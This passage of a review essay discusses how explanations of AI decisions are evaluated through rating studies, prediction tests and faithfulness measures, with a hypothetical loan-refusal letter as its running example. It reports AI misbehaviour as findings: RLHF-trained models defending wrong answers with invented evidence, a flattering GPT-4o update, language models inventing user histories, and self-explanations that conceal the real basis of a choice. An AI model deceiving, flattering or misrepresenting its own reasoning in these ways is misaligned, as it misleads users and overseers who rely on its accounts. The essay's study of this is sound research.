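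Fleisher thinks these worries about scientific models "miss the mark". The two sides disagree partly because they have different readers in mind. Fleisher asks whether a simplified model can provide understanding at all, while Mittelstadt and colleagues ask whether it will do so for someone who doesn't know its limits. Sullivan, who takes idealization as seriously as Fleisher does, observes that the gas law succeeds mainly because its audience knows enough physics to recognize its idealizations. This observation supports Fleisher when the reader is an engineer debugging a classifier, and Mittelstadt and colleagues when the reader is a person with a refusal letter.

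Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer counterfactual explanations, which software can calculate exactly from the original model, without approximating it. But each one describes only a single alternative, which may not be relevant to the reader. Sullivan adds that choosing one alternative from many is itself a kind of idealization.

### Harmless and misleading omissions

Every readable explanation omits something, so the question is which omissions do harm. Sullivan borrows the philosopher Michael Strevens's rule that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The Dutch health institute RIVM broke this rule in 2021 when it built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. People wanted to know how much each source contributed, but the model attributed too much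 of the pollution to farms, and the simplification was later dropped.

Sullivan turns the rule into a test. An explanation passes if the decision stays the same when any combination of the factors it treats as irrelevant is removed from the input. The short letter treats income, credit history and postcode as irrelevant. If removing a factor means giving the applicant no points for it, the letter passes, because the total falls and the lender still refuses. But if it means that the factor no longer counts against the applicant, the letter fails, because full marks for income and postcode would bring the total to 70 and get the loan approved without any change in the debt.

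The result thus depends on what replaces the missing factor. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the same difficulty with salaries. A lending model needs a salary figure to assess a person, so a researcher has to substitute another figure, and it is unclear which. The choice is easier for the applicant, who wants to know what would have got them the loan, so full marks are the better comparison.

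Sullivan applied the rule to feature attributions and counterfactual explanations and found widespread failure. The analysis was qualitative and assumed that the methods aim at Strevens' kind of idealization. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had carried out the removal test, but cites an earlier comparison in which the best feature-based method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time. Even full agreement would not prove that a method had identified the right factors.

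What counts as a difference also depends on the purpose. de Regt (2018), reviewing *True Enough*, asks "true enough for what?" For a refusal letter, a workable rule is that an omission is misleading if learning what was left out would change how the reader acts, and harmless otherwise. The lender's software presumably also checks that applicants are adults, but leaving this out changes nothing for a 40-year-old. Leaving out the other three scoring factors leads the applicant to pay down a debt in the belief that this will be enough. A preference for simple texts is dangerous to the extent that it favours misleading omissions. To find out whether it does, evaluators have to tell readers what is missing or watch what they do.

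A short text can pass. The lender could write, "You scored 40 points and needed 65. Clearing your debt would bring you to 60, so you would also need at least five more points for income or credit history." This is still easy to read, and an applicant who follows it will get the loan. It leaves out the postcode, which hardly matters to someone who only wants to reapply. But an applicant who would have contested the postcode rule won't learn that it exists.

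Sullivan discusses the same conflict between advice and explanation. Advice can include only things a person can change, so it has to leave out race and gender even if one of them influenced the decision most. Sullivan accepts this as long as the text makes clear that it does not explain the decision. The lender could send its two sentences under the heading "How to get approved", but not under "Why we refused you".

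## Rating studies: what readers prefer

Herman's argument depends on the claim that people who rate explanations prefer simple ones. Researchers can test this by asking people how clear, satisfying, trustworthy or helpful they find different explanations. The claim is wrong as a general rule, since people in several recent studies preferred texts with more content. This preference is also a problem, because they liked the extra content even when a language model had made it up.

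### How a rating study works

Participants usually read an explanation and rate how much they agree with a series of statements on a scale from 1 to 5. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) used statements such as "I am satisfied with the explanation". Other researchers show participants two versions side by side and ask which is better and by how much, or ask them to rank several versions. Comparisons make small differences easier to see, but the preferred version may still be a poor explanation.

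All these designs measure participants' impressions. A participant can report that a text seems to make a system more transparent, but she can't compare the text with the system itself. The designs are good at showing what causes an impression, because researchers can change only the text and keep everything else the same.

### Evidence that people prefer simplicity

The best-known evidence comes from psychology rather than AI research. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to act as doctor to an alien with two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one each. 96% of the students chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

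They may have chosen the single disease only because catching one disease is usually likelier than catching two. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Lombrozo therefore stated how common each disease was. In the version that most favored two diseases, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases strike independently, about 504 aliens would have both, so the pair was ten times as likely as the single disease. Over a third of the students still chose the single disease. Across all versions, students behaved as if a one-cause explanation were about four times as likely as a two-cause one before they took the stated frequencies into account. People no longer favored the single disease in a later experiment, where the probabilities made two diseases clearly the better answer.

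Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* adds that people favour simple explanations especially when they have no direct evidence about probability. A loan applicant has no such evidence about how often lenders refuse people for one reason and how often for four.

But the students were choosing between competing explanations. Each accounted for both symptoms, so anyone who accepted one didn't need the other. The hypothetical lender's two letters don't compete, because the long letter includes the reason in the short one and adds three more. Lombrozo's result suggests that an applicant left to guess would guess a single cause, but it doesn't show that the applicant would prefer a letter that leaves causes out.

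A text can also be simple in its wording. In *The Seduction of Easiness*, Scharrer and colleagues (2012) gave lay people easier and harder versions of scientific arguments. After the easier texts, readers agreed more with the claims and relied more on their own judgement of them, although they still lacked expert knowledge. This reliance on their own judgement may be the more worrying effect for a refusal letter, because an applicant who finds the letter easy may see no need to ask anyone else about it.

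### Evidence that people prefer more causes and more words

Zemla and colleagues asked participants to rate the quality of everyday explanations from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for accessible answers. Participants also rated attributes such as complexity and coherence. They gave higher ratings to explanations that cited more causes and to longer ones. Ulrike Hahn discusses the study in the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*.

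These answers differed in many other ways, so the team ran a controlled follow-up. One question was why China's population kept growing despite the one-child policy. One text said that rural families and ethnic minorities were exempt. Another said that people were living longer and that wealthy couples could afford the fines. A third joined the two texts. Across six such questions, 75 of the 90 participants rated the joined texts higher on average than the single ones.

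Hahn finds this less surprising if one thinks of explanations as arguments, since several arguments can make a stronger case than one. That holds only if the arguments are true, which the participants may not have considered. One text in the study cited a falling death rate, although China's death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. The researchers suspect that people took the stated causes as true.

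Participants rated an answer lower if they saw gaps in it. This qualifies one condition of Herman's argument, that raters overlook what a text omits. Readers seem to dislike gaps they can see, such as a missing step between a cause and its effect. The lender's short letter has no visible gap, because the refusal follows directly from "your debt is too high".

Longer explanations can impress people even when the extra length brings no benefit. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), people read a language model's explanations of its answers and judged how likely the answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but the answers were no more accurate.

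The results about the number of causes conflict less than they seem to. In an experiment with 544 adults, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* found the strongest preference for simplicity when people chose between one cause and two as the explanation for two separate effects, as in the alien's case. The preference was modest when the two causes jointly produced a single effect, and in some conditions it reversed. *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?* (Lim, 2018) proposes "complexity matching", which means that people want an explanation about as complex as the thing it explains. This fits Zemla's participants, who said before reading that a good answer should give several reasons. One reason may therefore satisfy a loan applicant who thinks the decision depends on a single requirement, but seem inadequate to one who knows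 that banks weigh many factors.

There is also slight evidence that people prefer simpler AI explanations. In *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, Sinha, Mickus and colleagues showed three annotators pairs of explanations that gave each word of a sentence a weight. The annotators largely agreed on which explanation was simpler (scores of 0.84 to 0.92), but hardly on which was easier to make sense of (0.23 to 0.32). Their choices on the two questions also matched only weakly (0.27). Because the study had only three annotators and tested word weights, it can't settle how readers respond to explanations written in sentences.

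### Film recommendations with invented reasons

Wardatzky and colleagues had a language model write explanations for film recommendations. The recommender follows connections in a database. A typical path runs from a user who watched *Interstellar*, to the category "drama film", to another drama, *Dark Water*, which the system then recommends. The researchers varied the language model's input and asked 216 people to rate explanations on six qualities, including satisfaction, transparency and persuasiveness.

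| What the language model received, besides the film's title | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| A note that the reader is a casual viewer, and the goal of transparency | 3.63 |
| The same, plus films the user had watched | 3.57 |
| The note about the reader, plus films the user had watched | 3.49 |
| Only films the user had watched | 3.49 |
| Only the system's actual path | 3.12 |

Readers rated the explanations based on the path lowest, even though the path was the real reason for the recommendation. For the highest-rated version, the language model had no information about the user's taste or how the system worked, and it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre.

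Explanations with invented content could still rate well in this study, but that doesn't show that readers prefer falsehoods. The explanations based on the path, which gave the real reason, were also the shortest, at about 28 words in a single sentence. Ratings across all the explanations rose with word count, with a correlation of 0.458 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so readers may have wanted more text. The order of the top four also means little, because their averages are close and the participants hardly agreed with one another. The best agreement in any group was 0.11, not far above chance.

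The participants had little chance to notice the invented claims because they were judging recommendations made for somebody else. Wardatzky and colleagues think people might more easily spot false claims about their own taste. False claims about the system would still be as hard to spot.

Participants rated explanations as more transparent when the researchers had told the language model to aim for transparency. In both versions with that goal, the model had no information about the system's path, so its explanations could only sound transparent.

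Harder texts also got higher ratings, which had a correlation of −0.307 with a standard reading-ease score. This seems to contradict Scharrer and colleagues, but they compared easier and harder versions of the same arguments, whereas the harder film explanations often contained more detail. Readers may have put up with difficult sentences to get that detail.

### Sentences against highlighted words

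The advantage of sentences is clearest in a study of fake product reviews. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 online shoppers six reviews that a system had classified as real or fake. Each review came with two explanations: a short list of reasons in plain sentences, and a copy of the review with the influential words highlighted. Participants compared the two on a scale coded from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (sentences much better).

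Sentences were rated highest on all six qualities, with a lead of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for help with the decision, 1.04 for persuasiveness and 0.83 for low mental effort. Many participants found the highlighting arbitrary, and one asked for a short note next to the highlights explaining why they mattered.

The six favorable results largely overlap. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and trust and help with the decision at 0.96. Naveed and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. Only mental effort was fairly distinct, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.35.

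These ratings are not evidence that the sentences were faithful. The two formats also explained different systems. The highlights came from a classifier built to detect fake reviews, while ChatGPT made its own classification and wrote the sentences. A fair test of faithfulness would compare each explanation with the system it described, which Naveed and colleagues state they did not do.

They also designed the sentences to match what readers already believed. They interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews and used the answers to instruct ChatGPT to name cues such as exaggerated praise, contradictions or a promotional tone. They also asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language", and explicitly did not aim to reproduce the classifier's logic. High ratings therefore partly reflect that people like to see their own reasoning confirmed. That reasoning isn't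 always right. One interviewee had assumed that fake reviews were long and polished, and learned during the interview that some are not.

Part of one explanation for classifying a review as fake was that its writer said they had bought the product both for a daughter's Christmas and for a son's birthday. A shopper can find both statements in the review and decide whether they conflict (a parent could well have bought two), which makes the explanation useful as a guide to the review. But the shopper can't tell whether ChatGPT's classification depended on the two gifts, and would give the explanation the same rating either way.

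ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so any trust that the sentences created was deserved, at least for the verdicts. The study therefore could not show whether equally fluent sentences would have led people to accept a wrong verdict.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, came closer to isolating the effect of text. They showed 128 people seven charts that explained AI predictions, such as credit risk or a defect on a circuit board, with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose by 0.26. People with the least experience with such charts gained the most.

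The researchers did not separately measure whether anyone understood the model better. Their statistical analysis linked 0.24 of the 0.26 points of extra trust to the feeling of understanding, so a text that creates this feeling without improving understanding might raise trust about as much. Truss and colleagues also told the language model to mention accuracy improvements where it could, and the text about circuit boards stated that such charts had raised inspectors' defect detection rate from 82% to 93%. Some of the added trust may come from such claims.

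### Explanations with nothing in them

If people only need to feel that they understand, an explanation might satisfy them without giving a reason. Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but no informative content. People reported similar trust in the system whether the explanations were real or placebic.

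The result fits broader research, which Tešić and Hahn say has consistently found that people become more confident in something once they have an explanation for it. The explanation doesn't have to be good, although some qualities make it more convincing.

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, in *The Who in Explainable AI*, found a related pattern with three robots that fetch supplies across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots acted identically and differed only in how they described their actions. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only stated its next move ("I will move right"), and the third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers. The participants, 96 students on an AI course and 53 people with no background in AI, ranked the robots on five qualities.

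On every quality, the students preferred the robot that gave reasons. The other group clearly preferred it to the announcing robot only for friendliness. For confidence, intelligence, understandability and willingness to give the robot another chance after a failure, the difference was surprisingly small, too small to count as a preference. With only 53 people, the study could have missed a modest preference.

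The numbers came last overall, yet they were the only display taken directly from the robots' decision process. The robots' program scores each possible move and picks the one with the highest score, and the display showed these scores. A separate program wrote the reasons in the style of a person thinking aloud. People therefore ranked the faithful display below a plausible story, which is understandable because nobody had told them what the numbers meant. The students, however, ranked the numbers above the plain announcements for intelligence. Ehsan and colleagues consider this faith in numbers unwarranted, and it shows that technical training doesn't protect people from being impressed by an explanation's form.

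### When models learn from approval

Misreading a rating study may lead a researcher to choose the wrong explanation, but training a model on ratings changes every explanation it will write. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied this kind of training on questions about long passages and on programming tasks. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve of. After the training, people who had limited time to check the answers approved of more of them, but the model was no better at the tasks. People also accepted wrong answers more often. The model had become better at defending them, for instance by selecting or making up supporting evidence.

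The models in that study are old, but the problem has since appeared in a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model flattering and too ready to agree. The company later partly blamed a new training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Both cases concern answers in general, not explanations of how a model works. The risk is probably greater for explanations, because users can run a program to check it or reread a passage to check an answer about it, but hardly any can check a model's account of its own reasoning. Little then prevents training on approval from favoring a false account that sounds better than a true one.

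### The cues that raters reward

Taken together, these studies suggest that readers prefer explanations with signs that someone has properly accounted for a decision. These signs include length, detail, reasons in full sentences, agreement with what the reader already thinks, and the naming of several causes. According to work by Bechlivanidis and colleagues, summarized in the Psychonomic Society's *The Process of Explanations*, concrete wording often helps too, as long as it makes the important causes clear. Zemla's participants also gave higher ratings to explanations that seemed to come from an expert.

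Readers prefer simple explanations under narrower conditions. They prefer one cause to two when the two explanations are rivals and they don't know how likely each one is. Easier wording also makes the same argument more persuasive. But some of the shoppers who preferred sentences to highlighting still called the sentences wordy or repetitive and wanted the main points first.

So Herman seems to be wrong about which bias raters have but right that choosing by ratings can lead to less truthful explanations. A panel might well prefer the lender's long letter to the short one because it gives four reasons instead of one. The same panel might like a third letter even better if it described a careful review of the applicant's spending habits, even though no such review took place. Choosing by ratings favours whatever readers find convincing, and a writer can make an explanation more convincing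 by adding false details as easily as by omitting something.

### What ratings can measure

Ratings are the right evidence for questions about the reader's impression, such as whether loan applicants find a letter clear, whether employees would accept a tool's explanations in their daily work, or which of two layouts they would rather use. Low ratings are particularly informative. If shoppers say they can't see why certain words are highlighted, the highlighting has not worked for them, even if it is perfectly faithful.

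Readers who rate an explanation as clear believe they understand it, but they may not. Ratings often fail to match how well people perform with an explanation. Similarly, questions about trust can show that people will rely on a system, but not whether they should.

Ratings depend heavily on who gives them. In Ehsan's study, students with AI training and people without it ranked the same robots differently, so a lender can't use its software team's ratings to predict what its applicants will prefer. The lender also needs many raters. Wardatzky's participants agreed so little that a few people's opinions of a letter would reflect their individual tastes more than the letter's quality.

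Raters also need a task, so that their ratings can reflect how useful an explanation is. Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, found that people rate an explanation more highly when it supports the conclusions they need for their current task. A lender could ask its panel to use the two letters to decide what to change before reapplying, and only then to rate them. The short letter might lose some of its appeal once people tried to plan with it, though they would still have no way of knowing whether the long one was true.

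## Prediction tests: can a reader foresee what the model will do?

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to predict what it will do. Researchers can therefore test an explanation by giving it to people, asking them to predict the model's outputs and checking their predictions. They call the quality this measures *simulatability*. It depends on both readability and transparency, because readers must understand the text and the text must contain real information about the model. A printout of all the model's learned numbers would fail the test because nobody could read it, and the hypothetical lender's short letter fails because it misleads applicants about the effect of paying off their debt.

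*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, its output and the explanation, and predict the output for a changed input. For example, an applicant attempts the second kind when they read the refusal letter and try to predict what would happen if they had less debt.

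### How much to include

A short explanation is quick to read but may omit what the reader needs. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) studied this trade-off with 17 people with no background in computer science. Each participant got personal music recommendations and several sheets of paper explaining them. The system first found 15 listeners with similar taste and took artists from their playlists. It then chose songs with 100 decision trees, branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness.

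Kulesza and colleagues varied how accurate and how complete the explanations were. The most accurate explanations described the actual trees, others replaced them with a single simpler tree, and the least accurate used one test on one feature. The most complete explanations showed all 15 similar listeners and a chart of the whole process, while the least complete showed five listeners and no chart. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had picked it. To score each participant, they subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

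People who read the version that was both most accurate and most complete got three of the four best scores, and most of those who read the version of medium accuracy and completeness scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium version to be the best compromise and the fullest version to overwhelm people. People with an accurate but sparse explanation also scored among the worst, apparently because the complicated sheets about the trees took up most of their attention.

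The study had only four or five people per version, so it can't rank the versions reliably. It is evidence against the rule that shorter is always better, at least for people who spend up to two hours with a system while a researcher asks them questions. It also checked transparency more directly than most of the later tests, because it measured people's descriptions of the system rather than their predictions.

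The highest score was only 8.4. All 17 participants assumed at some point that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although one of the sheets listed every input. A complete list evidently doesn't help readers who don't realize it is complete. People who read the crudest account of the trees gave the three lowest trust ratings, and one of them couldn't understand why loudness kept coming up. A loan applicant who gets only one letter couldn't notice such a pattern.

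Each addition to an explanation also takes time to read, and some additions take longer than others. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* measured this with rules about the food and medicine that suit imaginary aliens. Under one rule, dairy or vegetables suited an alien that was grumpy on a rainy day. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of the 367 who did well enough on practice questions and kept to a reasonable pace. Because the rules were true and complete by design, any wrong prediction was the reader's mistake.

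Newly defined concepts slowed people down most, by up to about 20 seconds per question. Greater length added around 10 seconds, and repeating the same terms added a few at most. People were also faster when a combination of conditions was spelled out each time than when it was replaced by a name defined in the rules. A lender's letter may therefore be harder to use if it defines a new term, such as "affordability band", at the top than if it refers to "income" and "debt" each time.

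None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer over harder rules. Applicants reading a letter from the bank may not take that time. Counterfactual questions did cause more mistakes than simple predictions. In early trials, people also seemed to find the rules easier to follow as a list than as paragraphs. Sentences aren't necessarily the best format for someone who has to work out a result, even though online shoppers in Naveed and colleagues' study preferred them to highlighted words.

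### Readers who predict the right answer instead of the model's

Participants in that study had to rely on the rules because nobody knows what aliens eat. When the questions are about real topics, people can predict a good model's output by working out the right answer, even if they have learned nothing about the model. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) tested how much this matters. In the study, 123 online workers saw questions about Wikipedia passages and were asked to select the words that a model had chosen as its answer, whether or not that answer was right.

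One of the models was good at the task. The researchers had trained the other to pick the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. If the question was when a name was "first recorded", this model answered "recorded" instead of giving a date. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw the passage with the ten most influential words highlighted, as identified by either plain gradients or integrated gradients.

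| What participants saw | Correct predictions of the good model | Correct predictions of the absurd model |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45% | 16% |
| Highlighting by integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |
| Highlighting by plain gradients | 79% | 69% |

Without highlighting, participants chose the right answer to the absurd model's questions 48% of the time and the model's own answer only 16%. They kept doing this even though they saw the model's actual choice after every question. Both kinds of highlighting helped a great deal. Integrated gradients did better on the good model and plain gradients did better on the absurd one, so testing only the good model would have made integrated gradients look like the better method.

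The same problem would arise with the lender's letters. An experienced loan officer can predict many decisions of any sensible lending system without reading a letter. The test should therefore include cases where the system does something a loan officer wouldn't expect, such as marking down an applicant for their postcode. González and colleagues recommend including models of varying quality and suggest invented subjects as another way to stop people relying on what they already believe.

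### Explanations that give the answer away

Highlighting can also help readers predict the model's output if it covers the words the model chose, since readers can copy them. Text explanations have the same weakness, which researchers call *leakage*. If a letter begins "You were refused because", anyone can predict the refusal, whatever follows.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. They used a language model as the predictor and had it predict each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. The gain from an explanation is the predictor's accuracy with both, minus its accuracy with only the input. An explanation leaks if the predictor can get the output from the explanation alone. Hase and colleagues calculate the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and then take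 the average of the two results:

leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 90 out of 100 explanations leak and help the predictor get 18 more of those 90 cases right. The other ten explanations are confusing, and the predictor gets two fewer of those cases right. The overall gain is 16 percentage points, but the adjusted score is zero because it averages the gain for the leaking explanations (+0.2) and the gain for the others (−0.2) with equal weight.

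Differences of this kind appeared in the real data. In one task, a model had to decide how two sentences were logically related. Given one system's explanations, the predictor correctly predicted 94% of that system's outputs, but the adjusted score was about −16 points because the explanations that didn't give away the output tended to mislead the predictor. Explanations written by people scored about +4 on the same task.

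Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself. By their estimate, human explanations leak about 85% of the time in one data set and 97% in the other, because people naturally mention the conclusion they are explaining. But leakage distorts ratings. Whether an explanation gave away the answer was the best predictor of how highly online workers rated it, while the adjusted score was not clearly related to the ratings. Leakage is therefore another cue that raters seem to reward, and it contains no information about the model's reasons.

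Counterfactual simulation avoids most of the problem, because knowing the answer to the original question isn't enough to predict the answer to the new one. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too, and if it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader.

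GPT-4 misled readers in this way. When Chen and colleagues asked whether it was hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, it said yes and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly was not hard to find. Checking the explanation's facts would not have revealed the problem, because none of them were wrong.

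Chen and colleagues gave each explanation two scores. *Precision* is the share of follow-up questions on which the model does what the explanation implies. *Generality* is how varied those questions are. For example, an explanation about all meat covers more cases than one about pork. On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01 to 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations. Plausibility ratings correlated at nearly 0.4 between raters, so random noise in the ratings can't explain the weak correlation with precision. These models are old, but the result is still among the clearest evidence that people can't tell how informative an explanation is by how sensible it sounds.

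### Subtracting what readers could already predict

A precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because readers might have got 75% right without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. They call their measure *Normalized Simulatability Gain*, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

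NSG divides the improvement in readers' predictions by the largest improvement possible. An NSG of 1 means that readers with the explanation predict everything correctly, 0 means that the explanation made no difference, and a negative number means that it made their predictions worse.

For example, the lender might change the refused applicant's file in ten ways, such as clearing the debt or raising the income, and ask readers to predict each decision. The counts below are invented.

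| What the reader has | Correct predictions out of 10 | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| The application and the refusal only | 6 | – |
| The same, plus the short letter | 5 | (0.5 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = −0.25 |
| The same, plus the long letter | 8 | (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5 |

The short letter makes its readers' predictions worse because they now expect an approval when the debt is gone. Readers of the long letter can add up the points and compare the total with the pass mark, if they know it. They still get two cases wrong because the letter doesn't give the number of points a higher income would add.

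The NSG becomes unstable when readers already predict well without a letter. If they got nine of the ten cases right without one, getting all ten right with a letter would give an NSG of 1, and getting eight right would give −1. A lender would need many more than ten cases to get a dependable result.

### How much self-explanations help

Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to self-explanations by 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave a company, or whether a car should swerve in a moral dilemma. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven data sets, and the two cases in a pair typically differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. Five other language models then tried to predict a model's answer to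 the second question from its answer to the first, with and without its explanation.

The explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. The NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, so at best the explanations removed about a third of the errors the predictors would otherwise have made. Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The NSG varied more between topics than between models, from an average of 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

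Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. GPT-5.2 produced one when it had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on and explained that it was following "the principle of not taking active measures". But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, and the explanation didn't mention gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair.

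The wider results give little support to the idea, suggested by this example, that models may hide socially sensitive reasons. When models predicted a person's income, changes in education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more common, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the relevant features. Some errors also occurred because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. For Qwen3-32B, this inconsistency would have limited even a perfect predictor to an NSG of 78%, but the actual figure was 36%, so inconsistency leaves most of the shortfall from 100% unexplained.

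Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations raised NSG more in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that a model has some privileged knowledge of how it makes decisions.

The advantage seems real, but explanations by unrelated models still provided about nine tenths of the gain. An unrelated model has no access to the first model's computation, so its explanation can only give a sensible reason for the same answer. Such reasons may work well because leading models weigh a patient's age or chest pain in similar ways. So most of the NSG in this study is not evidence that the explanations described the computation behind the answers.

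### AI predictors and human readers

The predictors in this study were language models, and people may gain much less from the same kind of text. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to changed versions of general-knowledge questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. This is 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could be chance. Their confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

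The volunteers' notes suggest when an explanation helps and when it misleads. One volunteer had to predict an answer about school lunches and found the relevant fact in the explanation, that eligible students can get free or cheap lunches through a program. Another read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a persuasive detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

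Explanations helped AI judges far more in the same study, raising accuracy by about 31 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the AI judges could decline to guess and may have done so less often once they had an explanation. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

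Chen and colleagues had found much better agreement between GPT-4 and human annotators, about as high as the annotators' agreement with one another (0.49 against 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But their annotators had passed an exam and followed strict instructions to decide only what an explanation implied. An AI predictor may be a fair substitute for trained people applying a rule, but a poor one for an ordinary reader guessing what a system will do.

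AI predictors may also have an advantage because they resemble the system they are predicting. Hase and colleagues predicted 600 cases themselves and were better than the language model at predicting human answers, while the language model was better at predicting the outputs of other models. The difference averaged 13 percentage points.

Another risk is that a text changes the AI reader's own answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models one another's reasoning traces on medical calculations, after removing explicit statements of the answer. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and they sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. The models were solving the problems themselves, but in a forward simulation, a predictor merely persuaded by the trace would appear to understand the other model.

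### Right predictions from wrong reasons

Yes-or-no questions about a table of features are also an easy setting for explanations, because the reader knows which features exist and only has to work out which ones matter. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead used mostly real conversations with chatbots. They looked for unexpected behavior, such as a mistake in explaining code, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a specific edit to the prompt would change it.

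In some runs, Claude could also use tools that read the chatbot's activations, including the English descriptions of internal states that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they identified the first as the cause of the second in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit made a difference. A description of what is active inside a model can be partly accurate and still not help predict what the model will do. This result doesn't contradict Mayne's, because the tools' outputs are not self-explanations, but it does show that gains on tables of patients may not carry over to open conversation.

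Good predictions don't prove that an explanation gives the real reason. Suppose the lender's system uses only postcodes, but its refusal letter gives low income as the reason. People in the postcodes it rejects nearly always have low incomes. If evaluators use ten similar applications from the lender's files, income and postcode may lead to the same decision in nine of them, and a reader who believes the letter will predict those nine correctly. But that reader would wrongly expect the system to accept a rejected applicant who gets a raise and doesn't move house.

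The evaluators could expose the false reason by changing only the income, as researchers do when they edit inputs to find causes. Mayne and colleagues allowed two features to change because tests of one feature at a time miss how features work together. They also used existing records because artificial edits can produce impossible cases, such as patients with medically inconsistent data. These choices make the test more realistic, but they also make it easier for an explanation to get credit for naming something that merely accompanies the real cause.

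A low score is also ambiguous, because the text may be false or the reader may have been unable to use it. Testing the same text on an AI predictor and on people can help distinguish these causes. If the text improves the AI's predictions much more than people's, it may contain information that people can't extract, but the difference could also arise because the AI predictor resembles the model.

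All these scores are averages over the questions the evaluators chose. Chen and colleagues recommend that the people who use or develop a model choose the changed inputs they care about. For the lender, these are the changes an applicant could realistically make, such as clearing the debt.

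## Decision experiments: do explanations help people judge and choose?

A loan officer may be able to predict what the lender's system will recommend and still not know whether to follow it. Researchers use decision experiments to test whether explanations help people make that choice. Participants see a question and an AI system's answer, and some also see an explanation. All participants then give a final answer that the researchers can mark as right or wrong.

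### How researchers measure overreliance

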